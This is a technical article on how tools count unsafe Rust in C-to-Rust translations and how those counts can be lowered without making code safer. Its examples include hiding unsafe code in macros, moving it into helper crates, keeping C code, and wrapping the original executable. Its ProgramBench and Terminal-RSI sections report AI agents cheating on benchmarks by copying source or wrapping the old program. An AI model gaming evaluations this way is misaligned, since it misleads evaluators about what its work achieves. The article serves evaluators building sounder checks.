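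### How cargo-geiger counts

cargo-geiger is an add-on for cargo, Rust's build tool. It reports on a crate and on all the crates it depends on. It parses each source file into a syntax tree and counts five things that can be unsafe:

- functions;
- expressions, the pieces of code that produce a value or perform an action;
- impls, which implement a trait for a type;
- traits;
- methods, the functions defined inside impls.

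cargo-geiger counts an expression as unsafe if it is inside an unsafe block or unsafe function. It skips bare names and literal numbers but counts everything else, including nested expressions. By this rule, the original `take` has eight unsafe expressions, only four of which are unsafe operations. The eight are the loop, its range `0..n`, and an assignment, a dereference and a call in each of the two lines inside the loop.

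Smaller blocks lower this count. If a translator removes `unsafe` from the signature and puts one `unsafe` block around the loop, the count stays at eight unsafe expressions. With a separate block for each access, it falls to five, because the loop, the range and one assignment are outside the blocks. All three versions perform the same four unsafe operations, and the two with a safe signature are unsound.

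The counting rules have also changed. The changelog for cargo-geiger's counting library (cargo-geiger, 2025) lists a fix in version 0.4.1 that made every expression in an unsafe function count as unsafe. Earlier versions looked only for unsafe blocks, so they would have found no unsafe expressions in `take` and very few in C2Rust's output. Figures from before and after the fix are therefore not comparable.

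Version 0.4.6 of the library started counting functions with the attribute `no_mangle` or `export_name` as unsafe, even without the `unsafe` keyword. These attributes set a function's name in the compiled program, where it can clash with another function's. For example, a safe Rust function exported as `malloc` could replace the C library's allocator. Rust's design proposal for unsafe attributes calls the problem with `no_mangle` one of the language's oldest open soundness issues.

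If a translator makes a `no_mangle` function safe but keeps the attribute, cargo-geiger still counts the function as unsafe. In Rust's 2024 edition, the attribute is written as `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]`. cargo-geiger's *geiger 0.5.0* appears to miss this form because it compares the attribute's outer name with `no_mangle`. Moving a translation to the 2024 edition could therefore lower its count of unsafe functions.

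### What cargo-geiger prints

For each crate, cargo-geiger prints two numbers per category, such as 10/311. The first covers only the source files that the build uses, and the second covers all the source files in the crate. To find the files that the build uses, cargo-geiger runs the compiler and reads the lists of source files it writes. It counts whole files, so a Windows-only function can add to the first number on Linux if it shares a file with code that Linux needs. It leaves out test code unless the user asks for it.

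A symbol next to the numbers summarises the result. A radiation sign means cargo-geiger found unsafe code in the files the build uses. A padlock means it found none and the crate declares `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. A question mark means it found none but the crate lacks that declaration.

The sample output in cargo-geiger's README comes from a scan of cargo-geiger 0.11.1. The tool's own crate has a padlock and zeros throughout, but the scan as a whole found 23,557 unsafe expressions, 20,550 of them in files that the build used. The dependency backtrace has a question mark, although its source contains 623 unsafe expressions, because none of them are in files that the build used.

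The sample in an early README gives zero in all five categories for the `libc` crate, because that crate consists mostly of declarations and cargo-geiger counts only functions with a Rust body. The later sample lists 10 of the 311 unsafe expressions in a newer version of `libc` as in use. That is still very few for a crate that gives access to `memset`, `strcpy` and hundreds of other unchecked functions. In the same sample, the crates that declare the functions of the C libraries curl and zlib have zeros and a question mark.

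The low figures for libc would be misleading as a safety score, but cargo-geiger's developers did not design it to produce one. The early README says the tool "isn't intended to 'measure unsafety'" and calls it a quick and dirty investigation. It also quotes a Reddit user who doubts that any sort of counting can help. Another user cites the web framework actix-web, where 1,025 of 37,602 expressions were unsafe, and concludes that auditing it would be a large job, whereas a crate with two or three unsafe expressions might take little time.

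cargo-geiger's broad definition is reasonable for estimating review work, since a reviewer has to read the whole of an unsafe function. It is less suitable for scoring translators, because inside an unsafe function it gives `s += 1` the same weight as a write through a raw pointer. Later versions of the README add the aim of discouraging unnecessary unsafe code, which is closer to how translation papers use such counts.

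### What the other scanners read

count-unsafe uses cargo-geiger's library but doesn't need cargo. It counts all the Rust files in a folder, whether or not a build uses them, and reports the safe code too. In the source of cargo 0.69.0, it found 238 unsafe expressions and 50,434 safe ones. It can also scan a translation that doesn't compile, as long as the parser accepts the files.

cargo-scan is a tool for auditing crates. It also parses source files, but it uses rust-analyzer, the program behind many code editors' Rust features, to work out what each name refers to. It can therefore recognise a call to a foreign function, and it reports each such call or raw-pointer dereference with its location. It reads the source as written unless the user selects an option, `-e`, that expands macros first.

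Siderophile, from the security company Trail of Bits, searches for unsafe expressions and uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which. It ranks functions by how much unsafe code they can reach, so testers know where to start. A safe-looking function can therefore rank high if it calls an unsafe helper.

Clippy reads the compiler's representation of the program, after macro expansion. It doesn't total the unsafe code, but a user can count the warnings from a rule such as `multiple_unsafe_ops_per_block`.

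ffimap also works inside the compiler. Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues (2026), in *Crustify*, introduce it together with a system of language-model agents that write Rust bindings for C libraries. A binding is a crate that lets Rust programs use a C library, ideally without writing unsafe code themselves. ffimap runs after the compiler has expanded macros and worked out types. This avoids several problems with simpler counters:

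- It finds raw pointers inside `NonNull`.
- It recognises a foreign function by its calling convention, so falsely declaring `memset` safe wouldn't lower its count of foreign calls.
- It determines whether other crates can reach a function, instead of relying on the keyword `pub`, which can also appear on functions inside a private module.

ffimap reports some unsafe functions separately. One such group is what Momeu and colleagues call seams, functions that only convert between a Rust wrapper and the C value inside it. An example is `from_raw`, which accepts a pointer from C. No Rust type can express that such a pointer is valid, so these functions have to be unsafe or expose a raw pointer. ffimap identifies them from a list of names that the user supplies, because a signature doesn't show that a function only converts. A function that does much more would also leave the main count if it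 had a listed name.

Momeu and colleagues describe ffimap as neither sound nor complete and use it to find places worth reviewing. Crustify's agents run it on their own work to locate remaining unsafe code and raw pointers. It was fast enough for this: it took about 5 seconds to re-measure one binding and 13 seconds for another, while cargo-geiger took 11 to 12 seconds for each.

### Hiding unsafe code in macros

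Two macros are enough to remove the word `unsafe` from `take`:

```rust
macro_rules! get {
    ($p:expr) => { unsafe { *$p } };
}
macro_rules! set {
    ($p:expr, $v:expr) => { unsafe { *$p = $v } };
}

fn take(p: *mut i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        s += get!(p.add(i));
        set!(p.add(i), 0);
    }
    s
}
```

The compiler replaces `$p` with `p.add(i)`, so `get!(p.add(i))` expands to `unsafe { *p.add(i) }`. The expanded function performs the same four unsafe operations as the original. It is also unsound, because safe code can call it with any pointer.

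If 100 functions use the macros this way, a text search finds only two occurrences of `unsafe`, but the expanded program has 200 unsafe blocks and 400 unsafe operations. If the macros are in another crate, a text search of the translated crate finds no occurrences.

cargo-geiger finds nothing in either case. Its parser keeps the body of a macro, and the arguments of each use, as unprocessed text, so it never reaches the unsafe blocks. The README lists this as a known issue. The table compares the results for `take`, including the two macros where they are in the same crate.

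| Version of `take` | Word `unsafe` | Unsafe expressions in cargo-geiger | Unsafe blocks after expansion | Unsafe operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Safe signature, one block around the loop | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Safe signature, one block per access | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Macros in the same crate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Macros in another crate | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Slice parameter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

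Counting unsafe blocks after macro expansion solves the problem for macros but not for functions. The compiler copies a macro's body to each place that uses it, but a function's body still appears only once in the expanded program. The careless `Ints` wrapper from the section on raw pointers also has two unsafe blocks that serve any number of callers. Because those blocks are inside methods, the count is two both before and after expansion.

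Programmers also use macros like these for good reasons. Crustify's bindings rely on ffibox, a library whose macros generate unsafe impls. Each impl is a promise about the C library, for example that a certain C function correctly frees a certain type. Whoever uses the macro doesn't have to write `unsafe`, but must still make sure the promise is true. The macros check that the C function takes the right type of pointer, but they cannot check what it does with the pointer, so choosing the wrong function can cause undefined behaviour from a line without `unsafe`.

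#### What Clippy's rule for macros catches

Clippy has a rule, `macro_metavars_in_unsafe`, that warns about macros that place their arguments inside an unsafe block. Rust's *macro metavars in unsafe*, the rule's source file, explains that such a macro lets its user write unsafe code without an explicit block. In `take`, this is how the calls to `add` compile in a function with no visible `unsafe`. The suggested fix is to evaluate the argument before the block:

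```rust
macro_rules! get {
    ($p:expr) => {{
        let p = $p;
        unsafe { *p }
    }};
}
```

The compiler now rejects `get!(p.add(i))` in safe code, because `add` is an unsafe function and the call is outside the `unsafe` block. But it still accepts `get!(p.wrapping_add(i))`, since `wrapping_add` is safe to call, and the macro then reads from whatever address it receives. The fix stops users from passing unsafe operations into the macro, but it doesn't make the macro sound.

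By default, the rule covers only macros that the crate exports. The macros above are private, so Clippy would not warn about them unless the project changed the default. The rule also ignores macros from other crates and macros the program never uses, because it examines the expanded code.

### What `forbid(unsafe_code)` allows

The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` seems to avoid these difficulties, because the compiler enforces it. According to cargo-geiger's README, finding all unsafe code is probably too ambitious a goal, and scanning for this line is a reliable alternative. The tool's `--forbid-only` mode reads only the entry file of each crate and doesn't run the compiler.

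The `forbid` setting is stricter than `deny`. A module can switch `deny` off for itself, but nothing inside the crate can override `forbid`, as the blog post *forbid means forbid, until linkme needs a word* explains. Both settings control the same compiler check, which also rejects attributes such as `no_mangle`.

The check treats a macro differently depending on which crate defines it. If the translated crate defines `get` and `set`, the compiler checks the expanded code and rejects it. The compiler skips many of its checks on code from another crate's macro. Rust's compiler documentation describes an internal function that identifies such code for this purpose.

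japaric (2018), who writes macros for other programmers, started a discussion with Rust's developers that includes the compiler code responsible. This code drops a warning about a foreign macro's output unless the check has opted in to reporting it. If the translator moves `get` and `set` to another crate, the main crate may therefore compile under `forbid` even though `take` still contains all four unsafe operations. japaric saw an advantage in the change, since macros that generate unsafe code would no longer break the builds of users who deny it, but had been relying on the old behaviour to prevent a mistake by users.

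The compiler's `allow_internal_unsafe` attribute also exempts a macro from the check wherever programmers use it. The attribute is experimental, and ordinary projects can't use it with a stable release of the compiler. A crate that forbids unsafe code can't define such a macro itself. Rust's *lint forbid internal unsafe* tests this with a macro called `evil`, which wraps its argument in an unsafe block. The compiler is expected to reject the macro's definition.

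Foreign macros are not always exempt. In the project that the blog post describes, a macro from the crate linkme triggered the check, and the developer had to allow unsafe code in a couple of files. This may be because macros can attach source positions from the user's own code to their output, so the compiler no longer treats that output as foreign.

A padlock in cargo-geiger's output is therefore good evidence that nobody wrote unsafe code directly in a crate, but it doesn't rule out unsafe code from another crate's macros. Anyone who uses `forbid` as a gate for a translator could also count the unsafe blocks in the code after macro expansion, where the expected number is zero.

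### Four scanners on two bindings

Momeu and colleagues ran ffimap, cargo-geiger 0.14.0, cargo-scan and Clippy on two bindings for libgit2, a C library for working with Git repositories. Crustify's agents wrote one binding, which has 17,571 lines of code, and volunteers maintain the other, git2-rs, which has 15,434. The comparison leaves out tests and the separate crates that declare the C functions. Momeu and colleagues did not run Siderophile because it needs an older version of the Rust tools.

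The last column of the table names the binding with the lower count.

| Measure | Scanner | Crustify | git2-rs | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe functions | ffimap | 166 | 124 | git2-rs |
| Unsafe functions | cargo-geiger | 156 | 123 | git2-rs |
| Unsafe impls | ffimap | 324 | 8 | git2-rs |
| Unsafe impls | cargo-geiger and cargo-scan | 266 | 8 | git2-rs |
| Unsafe expressions | cargo-geiger | 6,448 | 3,336 | git2-rs |
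| Unsafe blocks | ffimap | 2,097 | 1,004 | git2-rs |
| Lines in unsafe blocks | ffimap | 2,911 | 3,497 | Crustify |
| Blocks with several unsafe operations | Clippy | 0 | 400 | Crustify |
| Foreign calls | ffimap | 592 | 674 | Crustify |
| Foreign calls | cargo-scan | 523 | 228 | git2-rs |
| Foreign calls | cargo-scan with `-e` | 540 | 646 | Crustify |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | ffimap | 443 | 291 | git2-rs |
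| Raw-pointer dereferences | cargo-scan | 55 | 215 | Crustify |

#### Blocks, lines and expressions

Crustify's binding has 2.1 times as many unsafe blocks as git2-rs, but they cover 17% fewer lines. This is because Crustify's agents follow a rule that allows only one unsafe operation per block. Their blocks average 1.4 lines, compared with 3.5 in git2-rs. Clippy found no violations of this rule.

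Crustify's binding has 93% more unsafe expressions than git2-rs by cargo-geiger's count. Momeu and colleagues attribute this to the narrow blocks too, but narrow blocks should lower the number of unsafe expressions, as they did in `take`. Macros probably explain part of the gap. Most of git2-rs's foreign calls go through a macro, and cargo-geiger doesn't count the expressions in a macro's arguments, so its count for git2-rs is likely too low.

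#### What the scanners missed in macros

ffimap found 324 unsafe impls in Crustify's binding and cargo-geiger found 266. The missing 58, or 18%, are exactly those that ffibox's macros generate. cargo-scan also reported 266, even with macro expansion on. git2-rs has only eight unsafe impls, and all three tools found them.

ffibox collects the promises about C functions in unsafe impls so that a reviewer can check each one against the C function it names. A large number of these impls is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. A binding without such a system makes similar promises throughout its code, and a count of impls misses them.

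For Crustify's binding, cargo-geiger reported 156 unsafe functions and ffimap reported 166, but the two tools disagree more than these totals suggest. cargo-geiger missed 18 functions that macros generate. Its total is only ten lower because it also counted some items that ffimap doesn't treat as function definitions, such as methods that an unsafe trait only declares.

Macros had their largest effect on the count of foreign calls in git2-rs. cargo-scan found 228 without expanding macros and 646 after expanding them, while ffimap found 674. Without expansion, git2-rs appears to make fewer than half as many foreign calls as Crustify's binding, but the expanded count is higher than Crustify's. A scanner that doesn't expand macros misses about two-thirds of the calls in git2-rs, even though nobody wrote the macro there to lower a score.

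#### Dereferences that a parser skipped

cargo-scan found only 55 of the 443 raw-pointer dereferences that ffimap counted in Crustify's binding. Momeu and colleagues think this is mostly due to expressions such as `&raw const (*p).field`, which the binding uses to get a pointer to a field of a C structure. cargo-scan's parser doesn't support this syntax, so it prints a warning and skips the expression.

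A dereference in such an expression needs an unsafe context, but the expression only computes an address and doesn't read or write memory. ffimap's total of 443 may therefore include many dereferences that are less dangerous than those in `take`. Neither total separates these dereferences from ones that read or write memory.

A scanner can also fail without warning. cargo-scan requires a crate's configuration file to contain the literal version number, but Rust projects with several crates often set one version for all of them in a shared file. In that case, cargo-scan reports no unsafe effects and exits as if the scan had succeeded, which an automated scoring system could easily record as a perfect score. Momeu and colleagues noticed the problem and scanned a copy with the version filled in. One safeguard is to add a known unsafe operation to each project before the scan and reject any result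 that doesn't include it.

#### How the ranking depends on the measure

ffimap's developers also built one of the two bindings, and they judge the other scanners against ffimap. For git2-rs, the other tools agree fairly well with ffimap's figures. cargo-geiger is within one unsafe function, and cargo-scan is within about 4% on foreign calls after macro expansion. No other tool confirms ffimap's count of dereferences for either binding.

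Even if all of ffimap's figures are right, which binding has less unsafe code depends on the measure. git2-rs has fewer unsafe functions, impls, blocks and dereferences, while Crustify's binding has fewer unsafe lines and foreign calls. Adjusting for crate size doesn't change this. Crustify's binding has about 119 unsafe blocks per thousand lines and git2-rs has 65, but unsafe blocks cover about 17% of the lines in Crustify's binding and 23% in git2-rs.

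Someone who only uses the binding may care more about its public interface, which ffimap measures separately. In the part of Crustify's interface that Momeu and colleagues expect people to use, 1.6% of public functions are unsafe. This percentage excludes the conversion functions on the list of seams and the methods that ffibox's traits require to be unsafe. It also doesn't show whether the other functions are sound, and Crustify's reviewers had to fix eight defects in the binding that could cause undefined behaviour.

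With its default settings, cargo-scan finds fewer foreign calls in git2-rs than in Crustify's binding, but more dereferences. Switching the scanner to ffimap reverses both rankings. A paper that reports either count therefore needs to name the scanner and its version, state whether the scanner expanded macros, and list any code it skipped.

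## Moving unsafe code into helper crates and C libraries

Both macros and ordinary functions from another crate can keep unsafe code out of a count. Every count has a measurement boundary, the set of files, crates and libraries it includes. Code outside the boundary isn't counted, however dangerous it is, so a translator can lower the count by moving unsafe code there.

### Which code the counts include

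The table lists the usual boundaries from narrow to wide.

| Boundary | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source folder | The Rust files in one folder | Code that the build generates or downloads |
| Crate | Everything the compiler builds as one unit | All other crates |
| Workspace | All the crates a project develops together | Crates from elsewhere |
| Dependency tree | Also every crate that these crates use, directly or indirectly | C code and, usually, Rust's standard library |
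| Linked program | Also the compiled C libraries | Other programs that it starts |

Most translation papers count unsafe code only in the translated program. RustPrint's text search covers the Rust files of one crate at a time. *Beyond Source Code* analyses the compiler's tree for each translation. That tree includes the expanded code of macros from other crates, but not the bodies of functions in those crates.

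C2Rust's output depends on the `libc` crate, but Nitin and colleagues' count of unsafe lines in `cat` can't include any dependencies, because it almost exactly matches the length of the program's own functions. *ENCRUST* gives the same figures for C2Rust's coreutils output, so it must also exclude dependencies there.

A counter built into the compiler, like the one MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses for TRACTOR, can cover every crate in a build or only the crates in the workspace, depending on which crates cargo runs the modified compiler on. A paper therefore has to state which setting it used as well as the name of the tool.

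Some researchers limit which outside code a translator may use. A prompt in *SACTOR* (2025) allows `libc` as the only dependency. The prompt in *Generative Compilation* (2026) forbids unsafe blocks and all calls to foreign functions, including those in `libc`. A model can fail to follow a prompt, so evaluators still have to check the list of dependencies. *C2RUST-BENCH* (2025) instead has the model replace each call to the C standard library with a call to a decoy function, which is empty if possible. This removes the unsafe calls but also their functionality.

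### Moving `take` to a helper crate

Suppose a translator moves the unsound version of `take`, which has a safe signature but still takes a raw pointer, to a new crate called `helper`. The translated crate only has to call it:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]

fn main() {
    let mut xs = [3, 1, 4, 1, 5];
    helper::take(xs.as_mut_ptr(), 6);
}
```

Every count for the translated crate is now zero, including `unsafe` keywords and unsafe operations. Even the count of raw-pointer declarations is zero, because the program never stores the pointer in a variable. The compiler accepts the program because `forbid(unsafe_code)` applies only to the crate that declares it. But the program has undefined behaviour, since `take` reads and overwrites the four bytes after the array.

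The compiler generates the same machine code for the body of `take` in either crate, but moving the function may make the program slightly slower, because the compiler is less likely to copy a function's body into callers in another crate.

A count over the workspace still finds the four unsafe operations if `helper` is in the same workspace, but if the translator publishes `helper` separately, only a count over the dependency tree finds them. EvoC2Rust's design would make it easy to move unsafe code into a helper crate, since its low-level operations are already in a fairly fixed set of unsafe blocks. But Wang and colleagues appear to include those blocks in their figures, and none of the translation papers reports a helper crate made to lower a count.

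### Keeping the original C code

A translator can also leave some of the C code untranslated. C2Rust does this on a small scale, because it keeps every call to the C standard library, as *Forcrat* (2025) points out. A count of unsafe code includes these calls but not the C code they run.

The translator can also compile the original C version of `take` into a library and have `helper` call it from a function with a safe signature. A count over the dependency tree then finds one unsafe operation, the foreign call, instead of the four in the Rust version. The count would still be one if that call led to 50,000 lines of C, so leaving code in C scores better than translating it into unsafe Rust.

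Researchers also keep C libraries openly and for good reasons. Rustine's translation of the program xzoom still calls X11, a C library for graphical windows, because *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* found no Rust equivalent. Crustify's bindings are meant to let Rust programs use a C library safely until someone translates it. In both cases, the unsafe counts for the Rust code don't measure how safe the C code is.

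#### Building the original source

A Rust crate can have a build script, a program that cargo runs before it compiles the crate. Build scripts often compile C code, so a project can contain all its original C files and still build with a single cargo command. A scanner that reads only Rust files doesn't count the C files. Searching the project for C files catches the simple cases, but a build script can also download the source. Evaluators can block internet access during the build and list the libraries that go into the finished program. The list is rarely empty, because Rust's standard library uses the C library on most operating systems.

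AI agents have reused original source code in a related task. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked them to write a new program, in any language, that behaves the same way. In an early trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the program's GitHub repository and copied its source code.

Yang and colleagues later gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly for looking up source code. These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks, often over whether agents were allowed to read the source of a program's dependencies. The final benchmark blocks internet access.

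#### Running the original program

A translated program can also start the old executable and let it do all the work:

```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code)]
use std::process::Command;

fn main() {
    let status = Command::new("./old_program")
        .args(std::env::args_os().skip(1))
        .status()
        .unwrap();
    std::process::exit(status.code().unwrap_or(1));
}
```

A Rust program that only starts the old program as a separate process has no unsafe operations, because starting another program is safe in Rust. Searching the linked libraries doesn't reveal the old program, because it isn't linked. Tests that compare outputs will pass, since the old program produces the output. Developers sometimes isolate risky code in its own process so that a memory error can't damage the rest of the program, but that has little benefit here because the rest of the program only starts the old one.

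Yang and colleagues occasionally saw agents submit wrappers like this. Before testing a submission, the researchers now delete every file with the same hash, a fingerprint of its contents, as the original executable, but this catches only exact copies. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) later sorted the cheating on ProgramBench into seven types, including copied source code, wrappers around the original program and disguised copies of its executable. Most runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview involved some form of cheating.

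*Terminal-RSI* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in a task that combined Rust and C. In one trial, the agent built the Rust and C components but had Python evaluate the arithmetic expressions, and the result passed both of the task's checks.

Neither benchmark scores unsafe code. The agents took these shortcuts because the shortcuts made the task easier, so an unsafe-code score would add another reason to take them. An evaluator can remove the old program from the test machine and log every process the translation starts.

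The table shows what would reveal each route, and whether anyone has observed it.

| Route | What reveals it | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Helper crate in the same project | A count over the workspace | No, only possible |
| Helper crate published elsewhere | A count over the dependency tree | No, only possible |
| Linking a C library | A list of linked libraries | Yes, openly, in Rustine and Crustify |
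| Building the original source | A source search and a build without internet access | Yes, on ProgramBench |
| Running the original program | Tests on a machine without it | Yes, on ProgramBench |

#### Safe code that never runs

TRACTOR's evaluators, Okhravi and colleagues, found a related problem in a translated library. Such a library must keep the C functions' names and signatures so that C programs can still use it, which requires some unsafe code. Ideally, a thin unsafe wrapper converts the arguments and calls a safe function. One team wrote a safe function, but its unsafe wrapper duplicated the function's work instead of calling it. The unused function lowers the share of unsafe code without making the library safer. A coverage report, which lists the lines that ran during the tests, would show that the safe function never ran.

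### When moving unsafe code is an improvement

Moving unsafe code into a separate crate is often good practice. According to *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024), the Rust community advises programmers to keep unsafe code minimal, well documented and hidden. The standard library follows this advice in functions such as `split_at_mut`.

*Forcrat* replaces the C input and output functions in C2Rust's output with Rust's standard ones. The new program still runs unsafe code inside the standard library. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) gives `read_line`, which reads a line of input, as an example of a safe function that relies on such code. But no safe call to `read_line` should be able to cause a memory error, whereas the C function `fgets` can write past the end of its buffer if the caller gives it too large a size. The replacement therefore lowers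 both the translated crate's unsafe count and the risk of memory errors.

The difference between this change and the first `helper` crate is that `read_line` has a sound interface. A sound version of `helper` could look like this:

```rust
pub fn take(xs: &mut [i32]) -> i32 {
    let n = xs.len();
    let p = xs.as_mut_ptr();
    let mut s = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        unsafe {
            s += *p.add(i);
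            *p.add(i) = 0;
        }
    }
    s
}
```

The length now comes from the slice, so a caller can't pass 6 for an array of five integers. Both versions of `helper` contain four unsafe operations, and the translated crate contains none in either case. Counting unsafe operations therefore gives both versions the same score, whichever crates the count covers, and a reviewer has to read the function's signature and body to tell them apart.

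Widely used crates also tend to get more review. Rao and colleagues audited the standard library's safety documentation and corrected it for 27 functions and other interfaces. The Rust project accepted all the fixes. A helper crate that a translator has just generated for one program has had no such review.

Even popular crates can have serious defects. Momeu and colleagues cite a study by McCormack and colleagues that found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 Rust libraries that call foreign functions. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) describes an AI agent that audits such libraries. The agent's instructions suggest splitting the search among several agents, because independent searches find different defects. A single review that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a crate is sound.

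A separate crate can also change after the review. Rao and colleagues give an example in which a function in a crate's first version reads eight bytes from any address, while the second version requires the address to be a multiple of eight. The function's signature stays the same, so a program that checks only the length still compiles with the new version and may now cause undefined behaviour. Pinning the crate's version prevents this until someone updates it.

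It also matters whether the total amount of unsafe code falls. Suppose 200 functions each contain the four unsafe operations in `take`, 800 in total. If a translator replaces these operations with calls to one sound helper, four remain in the workspace. If it moves the 200 function bodies into the helper crate unchanged, all 800 remain. The translated crate's count is zero either way. An unchanged total shows that the code has only moved, but a lower total can still be misleading if the helper is unsound, as with the careless `Ints` wrapper.

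### How unsafe code spreads through dependencies

Several studies have measured how many published Rust crates contain unsafe code. The table gives the share that do, not counting unsafe code in their dependencies.

| Source | Crates | Share with unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe in Rust*, undated | 3,638 | 29% |
| Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* | 15,097 | 29.4% |
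| Astrauskas and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Reid, in *How do programmers use unsafe Rust?* | over 31,000 | 25% |
| Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, data from May 2024 | about 127,000 | 19.11% |

The studies used different tools and samples, so the falling percentages aren't proof that programmers have become more careful. *Unsafe in Rust*, for example, left out crates whose only unsafe code was an unsafe impl.

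Evans and colleagues also looked at dependencies. They started with the 18,478 crates in Rust's central repository in September 2018 and kept those they could compile. On average, a crate depended on twelve others. The table shows where they found unsafe code.

| Where the unsafe code was | Share of crates |
|---|---|
| Only in the crate's dependencies | 38% |
| In both the crate and its dependencies | 23% |
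| Only in the crate itself | 12% |
| In neither | 27% |

In this table, 35% of crates have unsafe code of their own, while another table in the same paper gives 29.4%. Either way, the largest group is crates that look entirely safe but depend on unsafe code. Unsafe code was more common in the most downloaded crates, at 52.5%, which means that much of it is in crates that many others use.

#### Following the calls

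A program can depend on a crate with unsafe code without ever running that code. Evans and colleagues therefore built a call graph for each crate from one of the compiler's internal representations. They marked every function that contained an unsafe block as "possibly unsafe", then did the same for every function that called a marked one, repeating this second step until they found no more.

Sometimes a program determines which function to call only while it is running, so Evans and colleagues ran the analysis twice, once assuming that such calls lead to unsafe code and once assuming that they don't. Between 46% and 55% of crates had at least one possibly unsafe function, well below the 73% that had unsafe code in the crate or its dependencies.

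The method treats safe functions in the standard library as safe, even if they use unsafe code internally. Otherwise it would mark any function that calls `read_line` as "possibly unsafe". But in other crates, it marks any function with an unsafe block, sound or not, along with all its callers. The label therefore means only that the compiler hasn't checked everything the function might run.

The Rust Foundation found that 34.35% of crates call directly into another crate that uses `unsafe`. This figure includes calls to functions that contain no unsafe code themselves, and it misses unsafe code that a crate reaches through two or more others.

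#### Calls that leave Rust

The studies differ on how much unsafe code calls code in other languages. The Rust Foundation says that most uses of `unsafe` are calls to code in languages such as C and C++, but it gives no percentage. Evans and colleagues found that only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, while 65% went to unsafe functions written in Rust. *Unsafe in Rust* reports that about 30% of unsafe blocks and functions contained a foreign call. A few very large crates may explain part of the difference. The crate with the most uses of `unsafe` in the Rust Foundation's data gives programs access to Windows, and it could account for many of the foreign calls.

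### Why counting every dependency also misleads

Counting the whole dependency tree would reveal unsafe code moved into a helper crate, but would also include a lot of code the program never runs. The gap between 73% and 46% to 55% in Evans and colleagues' results gives a rough idea of the difference.

Counting unsafe code in dependencies can also penalise good decisions. Suppose a translator replaces 50 unsafe operations with calls to a well-tested crate that contains 500. The count rises by 450, although the program is probably safer. Copying only the needed function from the crate would give a lower count, but the copy would not receive later fixes.

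Counting unsafe code in dependencies can also hide differences between translations. Suppose two translations had the same dependencies as cargo-geiger, which contain 20,550 unsafe expressions in use. If one translation had 10 unsafe expressions of its own and the other had 100, their totals would differ by less than half a percent.

A better measure counts all the code written for the translation, including new helper crates, wherever the translator stores them. Evaluators can then list the existing crates the translation uses, with their versions, and any C libraries and other programs. They have to apply the same rule for which code to count before and after a rewrite, or moving unsafe code will look like removing it.

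## Counting the operations that need unsafe

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates translators for DARPA's TRACTOR programme by counting the operations that need an unsafe context. Okhravi and colleagues, who work on the evaluation, call this a semantic measure because it depends on what the code does, regardless of how much code is inside unsafe blocks. This count is harder to lower by rearranging code than the other counts are. Some rewrites still lower it without making the program safer, and the evaluators don't treat it as a score.

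### How the tool finds the operations

The ordinary Rust compiler must recognise every unsafe operation so that it can reject any outside an unsafe context. The laboratory's tool, unsafe_ops, is a modified compiler that lists unsafe operations in a report. These include calls to unsafe functions, raw-pointer dereferences, uses of mutable statics and inline assembly (processor instructions written directly in the Rust source). The laboratory has published the tool along with the benchmark.

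Okhravi and colleagues end their list with "and more" and don't mention unsafe impls. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* includes these among the five things the compiler does not check. An unsafe impl is a declaration, so a counter that looks only inside functions would miss it. This could matter for code like Crustify's binding, where ffimap found 324 unsafe impls.

Okhravi and colleagues print C2Rust's translation of a "hello world" program. The translation declares the C library's `printf` as a foreign function and calls it from an unsafe function, `main_0`. Its `main` function calls `main_0` in an unsafe block and passes the result to Rust's `exit` function. The translation has two unsafe operations, the calls to `printf` and `main_0`. Its three casts are safe, and so is the call to `exit`, although it is inside the unsafe block. A skilled Rust developer would write one line in `main`,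 `println!("Hello World");`, with no unsafe operations.

In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (2026), Dan Wallach, a programme manager at DARPA, shows C2Rust's translation of a slightly longer program, which greets the user by the name given on the command line. Fetching the name adds two unsafe operations, a call to the pointer method `offset` and a dereference, bringing the total to four. The new operations are risky because the translation, like the C program, crashes if the user gives no name.

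### Changes that no longer lower the count

Merging or splitting unsafe blocks does not change the operation count. Neither does putting a loop on a single line, deleting a comment that contains the word "unsafe", adding safe lines, or replacing the dereferences in `take` with `read` and `write`.

The compiler expands macros defined in the translated crate before the tool counts, so the tool counts the unsafe operations in `take` that the macros `get` and `set` would otherwise hide. Counters that read the source can't count the expanded code. Trail of Bits' *Siderophile* (2019) reports that its scanner can't inspect macros because it marks unsafe code at the source level. Another counter, rust-unsafe-analyzer, from the code of Google's Fuchsia operating system, reports macros that contain the `unsafe` keyword. It would find `get` and `set`, but it would count two macros however many functions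 use them.

The operation count also includes unsafe code that doesn't involve pointers. In *ORBIT*, Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026) measured raw pointers and unsafe lines in the output of several translators, including their own system of language-model agents. A competing translator's version of the radio library libm17 had no raw-pointer declarations or dereferences, so it would get a perfect score on pointer counts alone, but it had 49 unsafe lines. The program keeps data in mutable statics, and every read or write of one is an unsafe operation.

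Conversely, one of ORBIT's translations of another library, libpsbt, has 44 raw-pointer declarations but no dereferences and no unsafe lines. Its operation count should be zero, because creating a raw pointer is safe.

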